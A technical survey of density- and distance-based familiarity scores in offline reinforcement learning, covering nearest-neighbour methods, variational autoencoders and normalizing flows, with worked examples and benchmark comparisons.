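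To make the search fast, DARL first passes every state-action pair through a neural network with random, fixed weights, which reduces the pair to fewer than ten numbers. DARL limits how much each layer can stretch or shrink distances, but the network can't preserve every distance, because any continuous map from HalfCheetah's 23 state and action numbers to fewer than ten must send some different pairs to the same point.

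In a small test, the logged actions lay close to either −1 or +1, with a gap in between. The distance score was high for actions in the gap, but a variational autoencoder gave them low uncertainty. An ensemble detected unfamiliar states but not unfamiliar actions.

In a second test, the researchers added noise to logged actions for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. DARL's score rose clearly at a noise scale of 0.1, while the ensemble did not detect the change. This test favours distance-based measures, because adding noise to an action moves the state-action pair away from the logged data almost by definition.

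On the Walker2d "medium-replay" dataset, which holds all the data collected while training a policy to moderate skill, DARL scored 99.4 and Conservative Q-Learning scored 76.8. On Hopper's "medium" dataset, which a partly trained policy collected, DARL scored 63.7 and BRAC, an older method, scored 77.8. Discarding values according to distance made little difference where the data included expert runs, but Zhang and colleagues found it essential elsewhere.

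*Policy Regularization with Dataset Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Ran, Li et al., 2023) introduces PRDC, which uses this distance to regularize the policy. For a logged state s, the policy proposes an action π(s), and PRDC finds the logged state-action pair nearest to (s, π(s)), after multiplying the states by a weight β. Training then raises the action's estimated value while reducing the distance to that pair. Because s is fixed, training can reduce the distance only by moving the proposed action towards the neighbour's action. PRDC therefore doesn't measure how familiar s is or lead the agent back to familiar states.

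The nearest-neighbour distance lets a policy use actions logged in nearby states. Ran and colleagues built a corridor of 102 cells in which the agent must move right (+1) to reach the goal. At even-numbered positions, the log contains only moves to the left (−1). At odd-numbered positions, 1% of the moves go right. The pair (2, +1) is 2 units from the logged pair (2, −1) but only β units from (3, +1), so if β is below 2, the nearest logged pair supports moving right. PRDC learned to move right everywhere, while two methods that compare the policy only with actions from the same state failed.

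A very large β turns PRDC into behaviour cloning, because the nearest pair then always has the same state. With a β near zero, the policy can copy any logged action, regardless of the state it was taken in. On Hopper's medium dataset, β values from 1 to 5 worked well, but 0.1 and 1,000 did not. PRDC scored 100.3 on this dataset, compared with 59.3 for TD3+BC, a similar method that uses cloning as its constraint.

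In PRDC, pulling the policy towards the average action of the two or four nearest pairs, rather than the single nearest pair, left performance the same or reduced it. Averaging over neighbours makes sense for a density but not always for an action. For example, the average of moving left and moving right is standing still.

*DeepAveragers* (Shrestha, Lee and colleagues, 2020) builds its entire model of the environment from neighbours. To predict what action a does in state s, the method finds the k nearest logged states in which the agent took the same action. The predicted reward is the average of r − C · distance over these neighbours, where r is the neighbour's logged reward and C sets the size of the distance penalty. The predicted next state is the state that followed one of the neighbours, each chosen with probability 1/k. Every predicted state is therefore in the log, and the method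 can find the best plan by solving a finite table. The program solved a table of a million states in under 30 seconds.

The penalty C controls how strongly the plan avoids poorly covered regions. One test used CartPole, a task of balancing a pole on a cart, with 100,000 logged transitions and four numbers per state. With C = 0, the policies were extremely poor even though the data were plentiful. With C at a million, the plan stayed as close as possible to the logged data, which worked when the data came from a skilled policy but failed when they were random or mixed. Performance barely changed over a wide range of values in between.

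In their performance guarantee, the gap to the best possible policy depends on the average distance to the k neighbours, which grows with k, and on a noise term that shrinks roughly as 1/√k. In CartPole, k = 1 did slightly worse than larger values.

### Recent uses

Geo-IQL, the method in *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment*, adds a distance penalty to Implicit Q-Learning (IQL), an offline method that learns values only from logged actions. Geo-IQL computes the mean distance from each logged state-action pair to its ten nearest neighbours. The 30% of pairs with the smallest distances get no penalty, and the penalty for the rest grows with distance. Because IQL never evaluates new actions, Geo-IQL scores only logged pairs and can compute all the penalties once, before training. As a result, it discourages rare pairs in the log but doesn't measure what the learned policy does outside it.

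On Hopper's medium-replay data, the penalty raised the average score from 80.1 to 98.9. The real gain may be smaller, because IQL's scores had a standard deviation of 21.8 across five runs, and both Ran and colleagues and the DARL paper list 94.7 for IQL on this dataset. Scores on HalfCheetah and Walker2d did not clearly change. On hospital records of sepsis patients, the policy agreed more often with doctors' last few decisions (86% against 75%), but less often overall (64% against 69%).

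In recommender systems, *ROLeR* (2024) predicts a user's reaction to an item from the reactions of similar users. It uses the distance to those users as the uncertainty penalty instead of an ensemble, so the same neighbours provide both the prediction and a measure of its reliability, as in DeepAveragers. *Zero-shot World Models via Search in Memory* (2025) also predicts the next state by retrieving the most similar stored transitions.

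Robot monitors usually compare encoded camera images. The robot in *Adapting by Analogy* (2025) asks an expert for guidance when the current view is too unlike the stored ones. One baseline in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) is a nearest-neighbour monitor that stores examples of both successful and failed runs. It gives an observation a high failure score if it is far from the successes and close to the failures. This partly addresses the problem that an unfamiliar scene does not always lead to failure, but it requires recorded failures.

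### Behaviour far from the data

A distance needs no training, so the score doesn't depend on how well a network fitted the data, and adding new data only means storing more points. The distance also keeps growing as a state moves away from all the logged data, whereas the output of a fitted neural density far from the data depends on how the network extrapolates. PRDC and Geo-IQL rely on this growth in their theory. Like the error bound from Suh and colleagues, their arguments assume a limit on how much the value function can change per unit of distance.

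How fast a score grows with distance depends on its formula. The negative log of a Gaussian kernel density grows with the square of the distance, while R grows in proportion to the distance itself. SUMO's score grows more slowly, rising by 0.41 as the distance goes from 1 to 2 but by only 0.09 from 10 to 11. Some scores have an upper limit. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) scales each encoded input to length 1 before measuring distances, so no distance can exceed 2. Cosine distances, which many robot monitors use, have the same limit.

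### Search cost and high dimensions

The nearest-neighbour method avoids training, but it needs the data whenever it computes a new score. A million of SUMO's 40-number vectors take about 160 megabytes at four bytes per number, which is manageable. Comparing a new vector with all of them takes 40 million subtractions.

A k-d tree speeds up nearest-neighbour search by repeatedly splitting the data in two along one coordinate, so that each search can skip most branches. In few dimensions, the average search time grows only with the logarithm of the dataset's size, but in many dimensions the search can skip few branches. A common rule of thumb is that the dataset should hold far more than 2ᵈ points, where d is the number of dimensions. That threshold is at most about a thousand points for DARL's ten or fewer dimensions and about a trillion for SUMO's 40.

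DARL builds its tree in under a minute and trains about 9% more slowly than Conservative Q-Learning. PRDC searches the original coordinates but ran faster than Conservative Q-Learning on Hopper, whose states and actions total only 14 numbers. SUMO uses FAISS, a library for fast searches on graphics processors. Training MOPO took 6 hours 41 minutes on average with SUMO and 7 hours 23 minutes without it. Qiao and colleagues still name the computation needed for searches as a major limitation for larger datasets with more dimensions, and Ran and colleagues expect the same problem with images.

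Another problem is the concentration of distances, which faster hardware does not solve. As the number of dimensions increases, the distances from a point to all the others become more alike. *Behavioral Entropy-Guided Dataset Generation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites the classic paper on the subject, *When Is "Nearest Neighbor" Meaningful?* (1999) by Beyer, Goldstein, Ramakrishnan and Shaft.

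If each state has d independent Gaussian coordinates with a standard deviation of 1, the distance between two random states is typically about √(2d). Its relative standard deviation is about 1/√(2d), which is 11% for 40 coordinates and 2% for the 1,024 pixels of a 32 × 32 image.

A serious fault in one coordinate can have little effect on such a distance when the state has many coordinates. Suppose a sensor gives a reading five standard deviations from its mean. If that reading is the only coordinate, the typical distance to a stored state rises from 1.4 to 5.1. If there are 39 other, normal coordinates, it rises from 8.9 to 10.2, or 14%, which is not much more than the ordinary variation.

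Real states are less affected than this calculation suggests, because a robot's joints move together and its states vary in fewer independent ways than they have coordinates. SUMO's correlations on transitions of 40 numbers each show that distances can still be informative at that size. For camera images, most methods measure distances between the outputs of a learned encoder instead of between pixels.

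## Variational autoencoders

Kernel and nearest-neighbour scores keep the whole log and compare every new state with it. A variational autoencoder (VAE) is a neural network trained once on the log to estimate the density of states. Scoring a new state then takes the same short computation regardless of the log's size.

### The evidence lower bound

A VAE has two parts, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder maps a state x to a distribution q(z|x) over codes, where a code z is a list of numbers that is usually shorter than the state. This distribution is normally a Gaussian, so the encoder only outputs its mean and spread. The decoder maps a code back to a distribution over states, p(x|z). The prior p(z) sets how probable each code is overall, and it is nearly always a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in every coordinate.

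The prior and the decoder together define a density over states:

p(x) = ∫ p(z) · p(x|z) dz

This integral has no simple formula when the decoder is a neural network. Training therefore maximizes a quantity that can never exceed log p(x), the evidence lower bound ("evidence" is another name for p(x)). *PLAS* (2020), which describes an offline method built on a VAE, writes it as

log p(x) ≥ E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)),

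where the average E is over codes drawn from q(z|x).

The first term measures how well the decoder reproduces x from the codes for x. If the decoder is a Gaussian with a fixed standard deviation σ, this term is −‖x − x̂‖²/(2σ²) plus a constant, where x̂ is the reconstructed state. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution of codes for x and the prior. It grows when the mean code is far from zero or when the spread of the codes is very different from the prior's.

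The gap between the two sides of the bound is also a Kullback–Leibler divergence, between q(z|x) and p(z|x), the distribution over codes given by Bayes' rule. The gap is zero only if the two distributions are equal. *Bayesian Variational Autoencoders for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) describes training on the bound as approximate maximum likelihood.

### Different scores from one trained model

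The simplest score is the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖², where a high value means unfamiliar. Another is the bound itself, where a high value means familiar. One can also draw L codes from the encoder and compute

log [ (1/L) · Σ p(x|zₗ) · p(zₗ) / q(zₗ|x) ].

On average, this importance-weighted estimate equals the bound when L = 1, and it gets closer to log p(x) as L grows. *Supported Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (SPOT, 2022) uses this estimate to reduce the bias of the bound, though SPOT models actions rather than states.

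These scores can disagree about the same state. Suppose a robot has two joint angles that always move together, apart from a little noise. A VAE with a single code number z decodes it to the state (z, z), with noise of standard deviation 0.1 on each angle. The encoder is exact everywhere except at the rare state (2, 2), where it gives the codes a standard deviation of 0.4 instead of the correct 0.07. The scores are then:

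| State | Reconstruction error (from the mean code) | Lower bound, in nats | Importance-weighted, 100 codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5), common | 0.00001 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| (2, 2), rare | 0.0002 | −15.7 | −1.9 |
| (5, 5), far outside the data | 0.001 | −12.3 | −12.3 |
| (0.5, −0.5), angles no longer together | 0.5 | −24.9 | −24.9 |

A typical logged state has a reconstruction error of about 0.01 because of the noise. The state (5, 5) has a lower error than most of the log, so it looks more familiar, even though the robot never goes there. This happens because the decoder has learned that the angles move together, and (5, 5) fits that pattern. The bound does distinguish (5, 5) from familiar states, because the state's code is close to 5 and its divergence from the prior is 14.5 nats, compared with 2.3 nats at (0.5, 0.5).

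The bound wrongly ranks (2, 2) below (5, 5). The true log density at (2, 2) is −1.9, but the bound is 13.8 nats lower because the encoder's spread is wrong. Importance weighting removes almost all of this error, because some of the 100 sampled codes land in the right region. It helps much less when the encoder's mean is wrong. If the spread at (2, 2) were correct but the mean code were off by 0.5, the estimate from 100 codes would still be about 12 nats too low.

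### Reconstruction error as a penalty

*Offline Reinforcement Learning as Anti-exploration* (Rezaeifar, Dadashi and colleagues, 2022) introduced the use of reconstruction error as a penalty in offline reinforcement learning, in a method called TD3-CVAE. Online agents often receive a bonus b(s, a) on top of the reward for trying something new. An offline agent should avoid trying new things, so TD3-CVAE subtracts the bonus from the reward.

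Subtracting it from the rewards in the log would have almost no effect, because the logged pairs are the familiar ones and their bonus is close to zero. TD3-CVAE therefore subtracts it from the value of the next pair, where the new policy chooses the action. The training target becomes

r + γ(Q(s′, a′) − b(s′, a′)),

and the policy's own objective becomes Q(s, a) − b(s, a). With exact values for every possible pair, this would give the same policies as subtracting the bonus from the reward.

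The bonus is b(s, a) = β‖a − â‖², where β sets its strength and â is the action that a conditional VAE reconstructs. The VAE takes both the state and the action as input but reconstructs only the action. The bonus therefore mainly measures whether the action is unusual for that state, and it can be low even in a state that is absent from the log.

Rezaeifar and colleagues first tried random network distillation, a popular exploration bonus. It trains one network to predict the output of another with random, fixed weights, and the bonus is the prediction error. On a Walker2d dataset, this error was about the same for random actions as for logged ones. The VAE's error was mostly higher for random actions, actions taken from other logged states, and logged actions with added noise than for unaltered logged actions. It also rose as the noise increased.

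Over 12 D4RL locomotion datasets, TD3-CVAE averaged 50.3, slightly below the 52.3 of Conservative Q-Learning (CQL). On 12 tasks with a simulated hand, it averaged 42.6 and CQL averaged 40.3. The gaps were much larger on some individual datasets. On the mixed medium and expert data, TD3-CVAE scored 86.1 on HalfCheetah, compared with 62.4 for CQL, but 84.9 on Walker2d, compared with 111.0. Rezaeifar and colleagues chose the two penalty strengths by their results on these tasks, with one pair of values for all the locomotion tasks and another for the hand tasks.

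Later work applies the same error to whole transitions. *Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Reliability-Guaranteed Sequence Modeling* (2025) trains a VAE on (s, a, s′) and uses its reconstruction error to judge how reliable a model rollout is. The threshold is the largest error on any logged transition, so, like SUMO's cut-off, it depends on the single most unusual entry in the log.

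Reconstruction error ranked in the middle of the eight detectors that Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) compared in *OOD-RL-Bench*. They fitted each detector to 30 normal flights of a simulated lunar lander, whose state has eight numbers, and then introduced nine kinds of fault, such as noisy sensors and a stuck engine. They measured ROC AUC, the probability that a detector scores a faulty time step as less familiar than a normal one, where chance is 0.5.

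A plain autoencoder, which has no prior, averaged 0.705 and came fifth, slightly behind kernel density estimation (0.730) and ensemble disagreement (0.720). The best detector, at 0.874, compared each new state with a dynamics model's prediction from the previous state and action. This method suits faults that leave each individual state looking normal, so part of its lead reflects the choice of faults.

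### DASP: the density of the next state

Density-Aware Safety Perception (DASP), from Jiang and colleagues, uses the lower bound in place of the reconstruction error alone. Others had used the bound as a score before. *Off-Policy Policy Gradient Algorithms by Constraining the State Distribution Shift* (2019) took it as an estimate of how often a policy visits a state. *A Simple Unified Uncertainty-Guided Framework for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2023) applies it to state-action pairs when an offline policy goes on to learn online. DASP instead asks where an action leads. Its objective is to maximize

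E[log d_β(s′)],

where the policy chooses a in state s, and the environment then produces s′. This requires a density model for states and a dynamics model to predict s′. Jiang and colleagues get both from one network with two encoders and a shared decoder:

- q₁(z|s′) encodes the next state.
- q₂(z|s, a) encodes the current state and action, so it predicts the code of the next state before the agent gets there.
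- P(s′|z) decodes either code into a next state.

Training on the log maximizes

E[log P(s′|z)] − KL(q₂(z|s, a) ‖ P(z)) − KL(q₁(z|s′) ‖ q₂(z|s, a)).

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction of the next state. The second keeps the predicted codes close to the prior, and the third penalizes differences between the two encoders. If q₂ is exactly the average of q₁ over the possible next states, the last two terms add up to the usual divergence from the prior, and the expression is an ordinary evidence lower bound for s′, averaged over those next states. The proof by Jiang and colleagues assumes this equality, but training only approximates it, so in practice the expression is an approximate bound.

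In the program's loss, the first term becomes the squared error ‖s′ − ŝ′‖², where ŝ′ is decoded from the code of (s, a). The squared error has a fixed weight of 1, which amounts to assuming decoder noise with a standard deviation of about 0.7 in every coordinate. Small errors in posture therefore hardly change this term.

To train the policy, DASP adds Gaussian noise to a logged state, lets the policy choose an action there, and predicts the next state with q₂ and the decoder. It then computes a score R from the loss for that noisy state, action and predicted next state. The policy maximizes

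Q(s, a) + α · R,

where Q uses the logged state, R uses the noisy one, and α sets the weight of the correction.

The published formulas put the loss itself in place of R, which would reward unfamiliar next states. The explanation in the text and the reported values of R make sense only with a minus sign, which makes R high when the loss is low. DASP also clips R at a threshold τ. Above τ, the policy gains nothing from making the next state more familiar and can pursue reward. CORMPO has no such limit and adds a bonus for common states.

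During policy training, the predicted next state comes from the same encoder and decoder that the score then uses to reconstruct it, so the reconstruction term is close to zero apart from sampling noise. The score must therefore come mostly from the two divergences. One is large when the predicted code is improbable under the prior, and the other when encoding the predicted next state gives a different code from the one that produced it. The latter resembles ensemble disagreement, since training makes the two encoders agree on the logged data but does not make them agree elsewhere.

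### How well DASP works

Jiang and colleagues tested DASP on 15 D4RL locomotion datasets, with four training runs on each. DASP averaged 89.0 and had the highest score on 11 of the datasets. OSR-10, a version of the inverse-dynamics method by Jiang, Yao and Tan, averaged 86.2, and State Deviation Correction averaged 70.2. On six maze tasks, DASP and SCAS scored nearly the same, at 68.6 and 68.5.

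DASP's lead over OSR-10 is weaker evidence for the density term than it appears, because DASP's code extends that of RORL, an offline method with an ensemble of value networks that scored 85.7 without any state correction. Adding the density term therefore gains closer to three points than to the 19 that separate DASP from State Deviation Correction.

The researchers chose the weight α by the final score on the medium datasets. On Walker2d, DASP scored 108.6 with α = 0.05 but 100.0 with α = 0.1, while OSR-10 scored 102.0. On HalfCheetah, DASP scored between 64.8 and 70.4 as α ranged from 0.01 to 10, while OSR-10 scored 67.1.

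A more direct test of recovery is to push the robot into postures that the log does not contain. The policies in this test learned from the medium datasets, and the pushes came in three strengths. These are the scores after the strongest pushes:

| Robot | DASP | OSR-10 | RORL | State Deviation Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 54.6 | 50.8 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| Hopper | 89.5 | 94.7 | 82.1 | 75.5 |
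| Walker2d | 89.1 | 88.6 | 71.8 | 65.3 |

The comparison with RORL is the best evidence for the density term, because the two methods share most of their program and DASP scores far higher on HalfCheetah and Walker2d. DASP also scored higher than OSR-10 in seven of the nine combinations of robot and push, but most of the differences were small, and OSR-10 scored clearly higher in the Hopper result in the table. In seven of the nine combinations, DASP lost a larger share of its undisturbed score than OSR-10, so its higher scores after a push come largely from a higher starting point rather than better recovery.

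DASP also did better than OSR-10 when trained on expert data mixed with 50% to 90% random data, and on smaller samples of the medium datasets. Its lead on these samples grew with the amount of data, as one would expect if the density model needs a lot of data to be accurate.

The paper includes a check on whether R really tracks familiarity. For a set of logged states, Jiang and colleagues compared actions from a well-trained policy with random actions. They predicted the next states with either the true simulator or DASP's own model, then averaged exp(R):

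| Source of next state | Actions | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True simulator | trained policy | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| True simulator | random | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| DASP's model | trained policy | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| DASP's model | random | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.27 |

The score is lower after random actions on all three robots, and DASP's predictions give nearly the same values as the simulator. But averages don't show how much the two groups overlap, so they can't tell us how often R would rank a pair of states wrongly. The check also can't separate an unfamiliar next state from an unfamiliar action, because the action goes into R through q₂, so a random action could lower R even if it led to a familiar state.

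DASP's range is also limited. In the standard tests, the noise that creates "unfamiliar" training states has a standard deviation of only 0.001 for HalfCheetah and 0.01 for Walker2d. Jiang and colleagues raised it to 0.05 and 0.07 for the pushes. They acknowledge that far from the data, where every action leads to another unfamiliar state, the score is uninformative and the policy's correction becomes a random walk.

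### Where autoencoders go wrong

The state (5, 5) in the example above illustrates a general problem. Bouman and Heskes (2025) prove in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* that an autoencoder without nonlinear layers perfectly reconstructs some inputs arbitrarily far from the data. Such a network learns a flat surface through the data (a line in the simplest case) and reproduces every point on that surface exactly.

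Most modern networks use ReLU units, whose output is zero below a certain input and increases linearly above it. Beyond the edge of the data, units might stop switching on or off, and the network then behaves like a linear one. Bouman and Heskes trained small ReLU autoencoders on two-dimensional data and found regions well outside the data where the reconstruction error was lower than on much of the data. Sigmoid units, whose output levels off at both ends, largely avoided this, but deep networks that use them are harder to train.

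Bouman and Heskes found the same problem in images. They trained an autoencoder with a two-number code on handwritten 4s, 5s and 7s, then decoded a code from outside the region that the training images occupied. The result looked like none of the three digits, yet its reconstruction error was 0.014, compared with 8.47 for the best-reconstructed training image. They had to search for this image, and not every training run had such a region. In some runs, a region disappeared after one pass through the data and came back after the next. A detector can therefore perform well on test data and still miss some unfamiliar inputs.

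The lower bound penalizes codes far from zero, which covers some of these cases, but it helps less with states that lie between two separate groups of data. Suppose half the logged states are at −1 and half at +1. The decoder is continuous, so the decoded state has to pass through the gap as the code moves from one group to the other. The prior makes this worse because its density is highest near zero, in the middle of the codes. Even if the decoder crosses the gap within a code interval of width 0.1 around zero, that interval holds 4% of the prior's probability. Spread over a gap of width 2, this gives a density of about 0.02, or a log density of −3.9 nats. A decoder with a gentler slope would put more probability in the gap. In DARL's test with actions near −1 and +1, the VAE gave low uncertainty in the gap between them.

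Bouman and Heskes saw the same effect with images of 0s and 1s. A code from the border between the two digits decoded to a mixture of both. This mixture had an error of 0.022, while every training image had an error of at least 1.61.

Scoring the code instead of the state does not solve the problem. In the two-angle example, (0.5, −0.5) has a code of exactly 0, the most typical value possible, because the encoder discards the difference between the angles. The problem shows up only in the reconstruction error. The state (5, 5) has an extreme code but a nearly perfect reconstruction, so a detector needs both the code and the reconstruction error. The lower bound combines them, but with weights that depend on the decoder's assumed noise.

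Another weakness of the bound is that its gap varies from state to state. The encoder learns only from logged states, so it is likely to be least accurate where the log has few states. In DASP, the proof drops a divergence that depends on s′, so two next states with the same true density can get different scores. When the bound is computed exactly, the gap can only lower the score, so it causes false alarms in rare but real states, as at (2, 2), while a decoder that generalizes too well causes missed detections.

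How much errors in a VAE's density estimate matter depends on how the estimate is used. *Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) applies a nearly all-or-nothing penalty to actions whose density falls below a threshold. A small error near the threshold can switch the whole penalty on or off, whereas SPOT's penalty changes gradually. Gao and colleagues consider the errors of a conditional VAE too large and use a diffusion model instead. Even with an exact density, an unfamiliar input can have a high likelihood.

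## Normalizing flows and diffusion models

A VAE gives only a lower bound on the log density, and the bound's error varies from state to state. A normalizing flow avoids this problem by using an invertible neural network to map states to random noise, which lets us compute the exact density that the model assigns to any state. That density can still differ from the true one if the network fits the data badly.

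### The change-of-variables formula

Training adjusts the invertible map z = f(x) so that the mapped logged states look like draws from a simple base distribution p_Z, usually a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in every coordinate.

In one dimension, take a short interval of width w around a state x. The map sends it to an interval of width |f′(x)|·w around z, where f′ is the slope of f. Both intervals hold the same probability, because the map moves points without adding or removing any:

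p(x) · w = p_Z(f(x)) · |f′(x)| · w

Dividing by w gives the density at x. With D coordinates, the interval becomes a small box, and the slope becomes the factor by which f changes the box's volume. That factor is |det J(x)|, the absolute determinant of the Jacobian, a D × D matrix that holds the derivative of each output with respect to each input. In logarithms,

log p(x) = log p_Z(f(x)) + log |det J(x)|.

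The first term is high when x maps to a point near the centre of the noise distribution. The second, the volume term, is high where f spreads nearby states apart, which f should do where logged states are crowded together. If f is a stack of layers, each layer adds its own volume term. Training maximizes the total log density of the logged states.

The simplest flow subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. For the toy dataset (0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 2.0), this is z = (x − 0.52)/0.75. It maps 0.15 to −0.49, where the base density is 0.35, and multiplying by the slope of 1/0.75 gives a density of 0.47. The gap state 1.0 gets 0.43, almost as much, while 2.1 gets only 0.06. The density peaks at 0.52, which is also in the gap. This flow is equivalent to fitting one Gaussian to the data. Its slope is constant, so its volume term is the same in crowded and empty regions.

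### What each architecture must compute

Computing the determinant of a general D × D matrix takes on the order of D³ operations, on top of computing the D² derivatives in the Jacobian. Most flows avoid the D³ computation by making the Jacobian triangular, with only zeros on one side of the diagonal, so the determinant is the product of the D diagonal entries.

A coupling layer, the building block of the RealNVP architecture, splits the coordinates into two halves, x_a and x_b. It leaves the first half unchanged and uses it to rescale and shift the second:

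z_a = x_a,  z_b = x_b · exp(s(x_a)) + t(x_a)

The functions s and t can be any neural networks, since inverting the layer only requires subtracting t and dividing by exp(s). The volume term is the sum of the outputs of s. Successive layers swap the halves so that every coordinate changes. Scoring a state takes one pass through the layers.

An autoregressive flow applies the simplest flow to one coordinate at a time, with a mean and standard deviation that depend on the coordinates before it:

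zᵢ = (xᵢ − μᵢ(x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)) / σᵢ(x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

A masked autoregressive flow uses one network to compute the mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ for every coordinate in a single pass. Some of the network's connections are removed so that μᵢ and σᵢ depend only on earlier coordinates. The volume term is −Σ log σᵢ. Generating a new state is slower because its coordinates must be computed one at a time, but computing a familiarity score doesn't require generating states.

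One such layer is enough to model the robot's two joint angles, which move together. It standardizes the first angle, predicts the second from the first, and divides the prediction error by 0.14. This gives the correct log density for all four states, including (2, 2), where the VAE's bound was far too low.

A continuous flow replaces the stack of layers with gradual motion. A network v(x, u) gives the velocity of a point at position x and time u, and following this velocity carries a state x at u = 0 to a noise vector z at u = 1. Each side of a small box around the moving point stretches at the rate ∂vᵢ/∂xᵢ, so the logarithm of the box's volume grows at the sum of these rates, which is called the divergence, ∇·v. Adding it up along the path gives the volume term:

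log p(x) = log p_Z(z) + ∫₀¹ ∇·v(x_u, u) du

Training uses flow matching, which doesn't require computing the density or the divergence. It draws a logged state x, a noise vector z and a time u, gives the network the mixture (1 − u)x + uz, and trains it to output z − x. Scoring takes more computation. With ten steps along the path, finding z takes ten evaluations of the network. The exact divergence also needs D derivatives at each step, or 170 in total for HalfCheetah's 17 coordinates. Estimating the divergence from random directions takes less computation but adds noise to the score.

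### Bridges between clusters

Stacking the coupling or autoregressive layers above does not help with the toy data. The data have only one coordinate, so each layer has nothing to condition on and can only rescale and shift x by constants. The stack therefore still fits one Gaussian. A more flexible flow needs a slope that changes with x, steep in the cluster and nearly flat in the gap.

A continuous invertible map in one dimension either always rises or always falls. Four fifths of the toy data lie in the cluster, so a rising map that fits the data well assigns the cluster the lowest four fifths of the noise distribution, up to about z = 0.84. The lone point gets the rest, and the gap from 0.3 to 2.0 maps to a short interval around 0.84. If that interval has width 0.1, it holds 2.8% of the noise's probability, and the average density in the gap is 0.016. The simplest flow does far worse,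 with a density of 0.43 at the point 1.0, which is inside the gap.

The interval can be narrower, but its width can't be zero, because then every state in the gap would map to the same z and the map would not be invertible. The gap therefore always has some density. Making that density very low requires an inverse map with a very steep slope, which is hard for a network to learn.

The same problem occurs in higher dimensions. The noise forms one connected region, which a continuous map can stretch but not tear, so a thin filament of density joins any two clusters. The filament holds little total probability, but its density can still be high because the map can squeeze it sideways while stretching it lengthwise. A state in the filament can therefore look familiar even though no logged state is near it.

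### Two scores from one continuous flow

Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, compare two scores that use the same trained flow. They fit it to a robot's observations O, which combine encoded camera images with joint readings. The first score, lopO, is the log density from the formula above:

lopO = log p_Z(Z_O) + ∫₀¹ ∇·v(O_u, u) du, where Z_O = O + ∫₀¹ v(O_u, u) du

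A low value means unfamiliar. The second, logpZO, uses only the noise vector:

logpZO = ‖Z_O‖²

Here a high value means the observation is unfamiliar, because the log density of Gaussian noise is −½‖Z‖² plus a constant, which falls as ‖Z‖² grows. The second score, logpZO, doesn't require a divergence, which is hard to estimate for large observations. Observations contain 274 to 548 numbers in the simulated tasks and up to 6,732 on the real robots, where an exact divergence would take 6,732 derivatives at every step. Computing logpZO took about 0.04 seconds per time step in simulation, and it was the most consistent of the scores that Xu and colleagues tested for detecting failures.

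Leaving out the volume term also has a cost, which the toy dataset makes clear. Suppose a flow reproduces the kernel density estimate with h = 0.1 exactly:

| State | lopO, in nats (high = familiar) | logpZO (high = unfamiliar) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 (in the cluster) | 0.66 | 0.06 |
| 1.0 (in the gap) | −24.7 | 0.71 |
| 2.1 (beside the lone point) | −0.73 | 3.4 |

The gap state has an extremely low density, but its logpZO is unremarkable, since 40% of states drawn from the model itself would score higher. The state maps to an ordinary noise value between those of the two groups, so only the volume term shows that the region is empty. The squared length of the noise vector is better at detecting states beyond the outer edge of the data than states in gaps within it.

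The paper also describes the computation of Z_O in two ways. The main text follows the flow over the whole interval, but the appendix takes a single step, Z_O = O + v(O, 0), which changes what the score measures. At u = 0, the network receives the observation with no noise mixed in, so its input doesn't show which noise vector training paired with the observation. If the pairing is random, as in standard flow matching, the network's best output is the average of Z − O, which is −O. A well-trained network therefore gives a Z_O close to zero for every familiar observation, not a typical draw from the Gaussian.

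The one-step score is large when the network fails to output −O, which is more likely on inputs unlike its training data. This makes it a prediction error on a known target, like random network distillation, rather than a likelihood in the noise space. It may detect gaps that the full version misses.

### Flows fitted to states

*State Diversity Matters in Offline Behavior Distillation* (Lei, Cheng and Tao, 2025) fits a masked autoregressive flow to states in order to give unfamiliar states more weight, which is an unusual use of such a model. The task is to compress a D4RL dataset into 256 artificial state-action pairs that can train a policy by cloning. More varied data compressed better. On Walker2d, the medium-expert dataset, which mixes data from a partly trained policy and an expert, gave a better policy than the more varied medium-replay dataset when used whole (107.2 against 84.6),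 but a worse one after compression (42.1 against 55.0).

To preserve variety, the method divides each state's loss by d(s)^τ, where d(s) is the density the flow assigns to the state. With τ = 0.1, this raised the average score over six datasets from 35.3 to 38.8, and scores rose on all six. Policies cloned from the full datasets averaged 59.9.

Lei and colleagues note that the method depends on how accurate the density is, but the small exponent makes it tolerant of errors. An error of 10 nats in the log density changes a state's weight by a factor of only 2.7. The result shows that a rough ordering of states is useful, but it is weak evidence that the flow's densities are accurate.

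Thresholds and reward penalties need a more precise density estimate, which a flow may not provide when data are scarce. CORMPO performed worse with a flow than with a kernel density estimate on about 12,000 samples. An accurate estimate of state density can also support a control guarantee, as in Lyapunov density models.

### Flows fitted to actions

The next three methods model actions, so they don't measure how familiar a state is. An action usually has far fewer coordinates than a state, which makes it easier to model and makes it practical to compute an exact divergence.

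*Constrained Policy Optimization with Explicit Behavior Density for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduces CPED, which uses a flow with RealNVP-style layers. CPED trains the flow partly by maximum likelihood and partly as a generative adversarial network, in which a second network learns to distinguish generated samples from recorded ones. It combines the two because maximum likelihood alone tends to spread probability over every mode of the data, even very rare ones, and works poorly when the model can't represent the true distribution.

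CPED then restricts the policy to the region where −log p̂ is below a threshold. SPOT has a similar constraint but uses a VAE's lower bound. Unlike methods that keep the policy within a small neighbourhood of each recorded action, CPED allows an unrecorded action if its estimated density is high enough. This helps when the flow has generalized correctly, but CPED could also allow actions between two groups of recorded ones if the flow wrongly assigns them high density.

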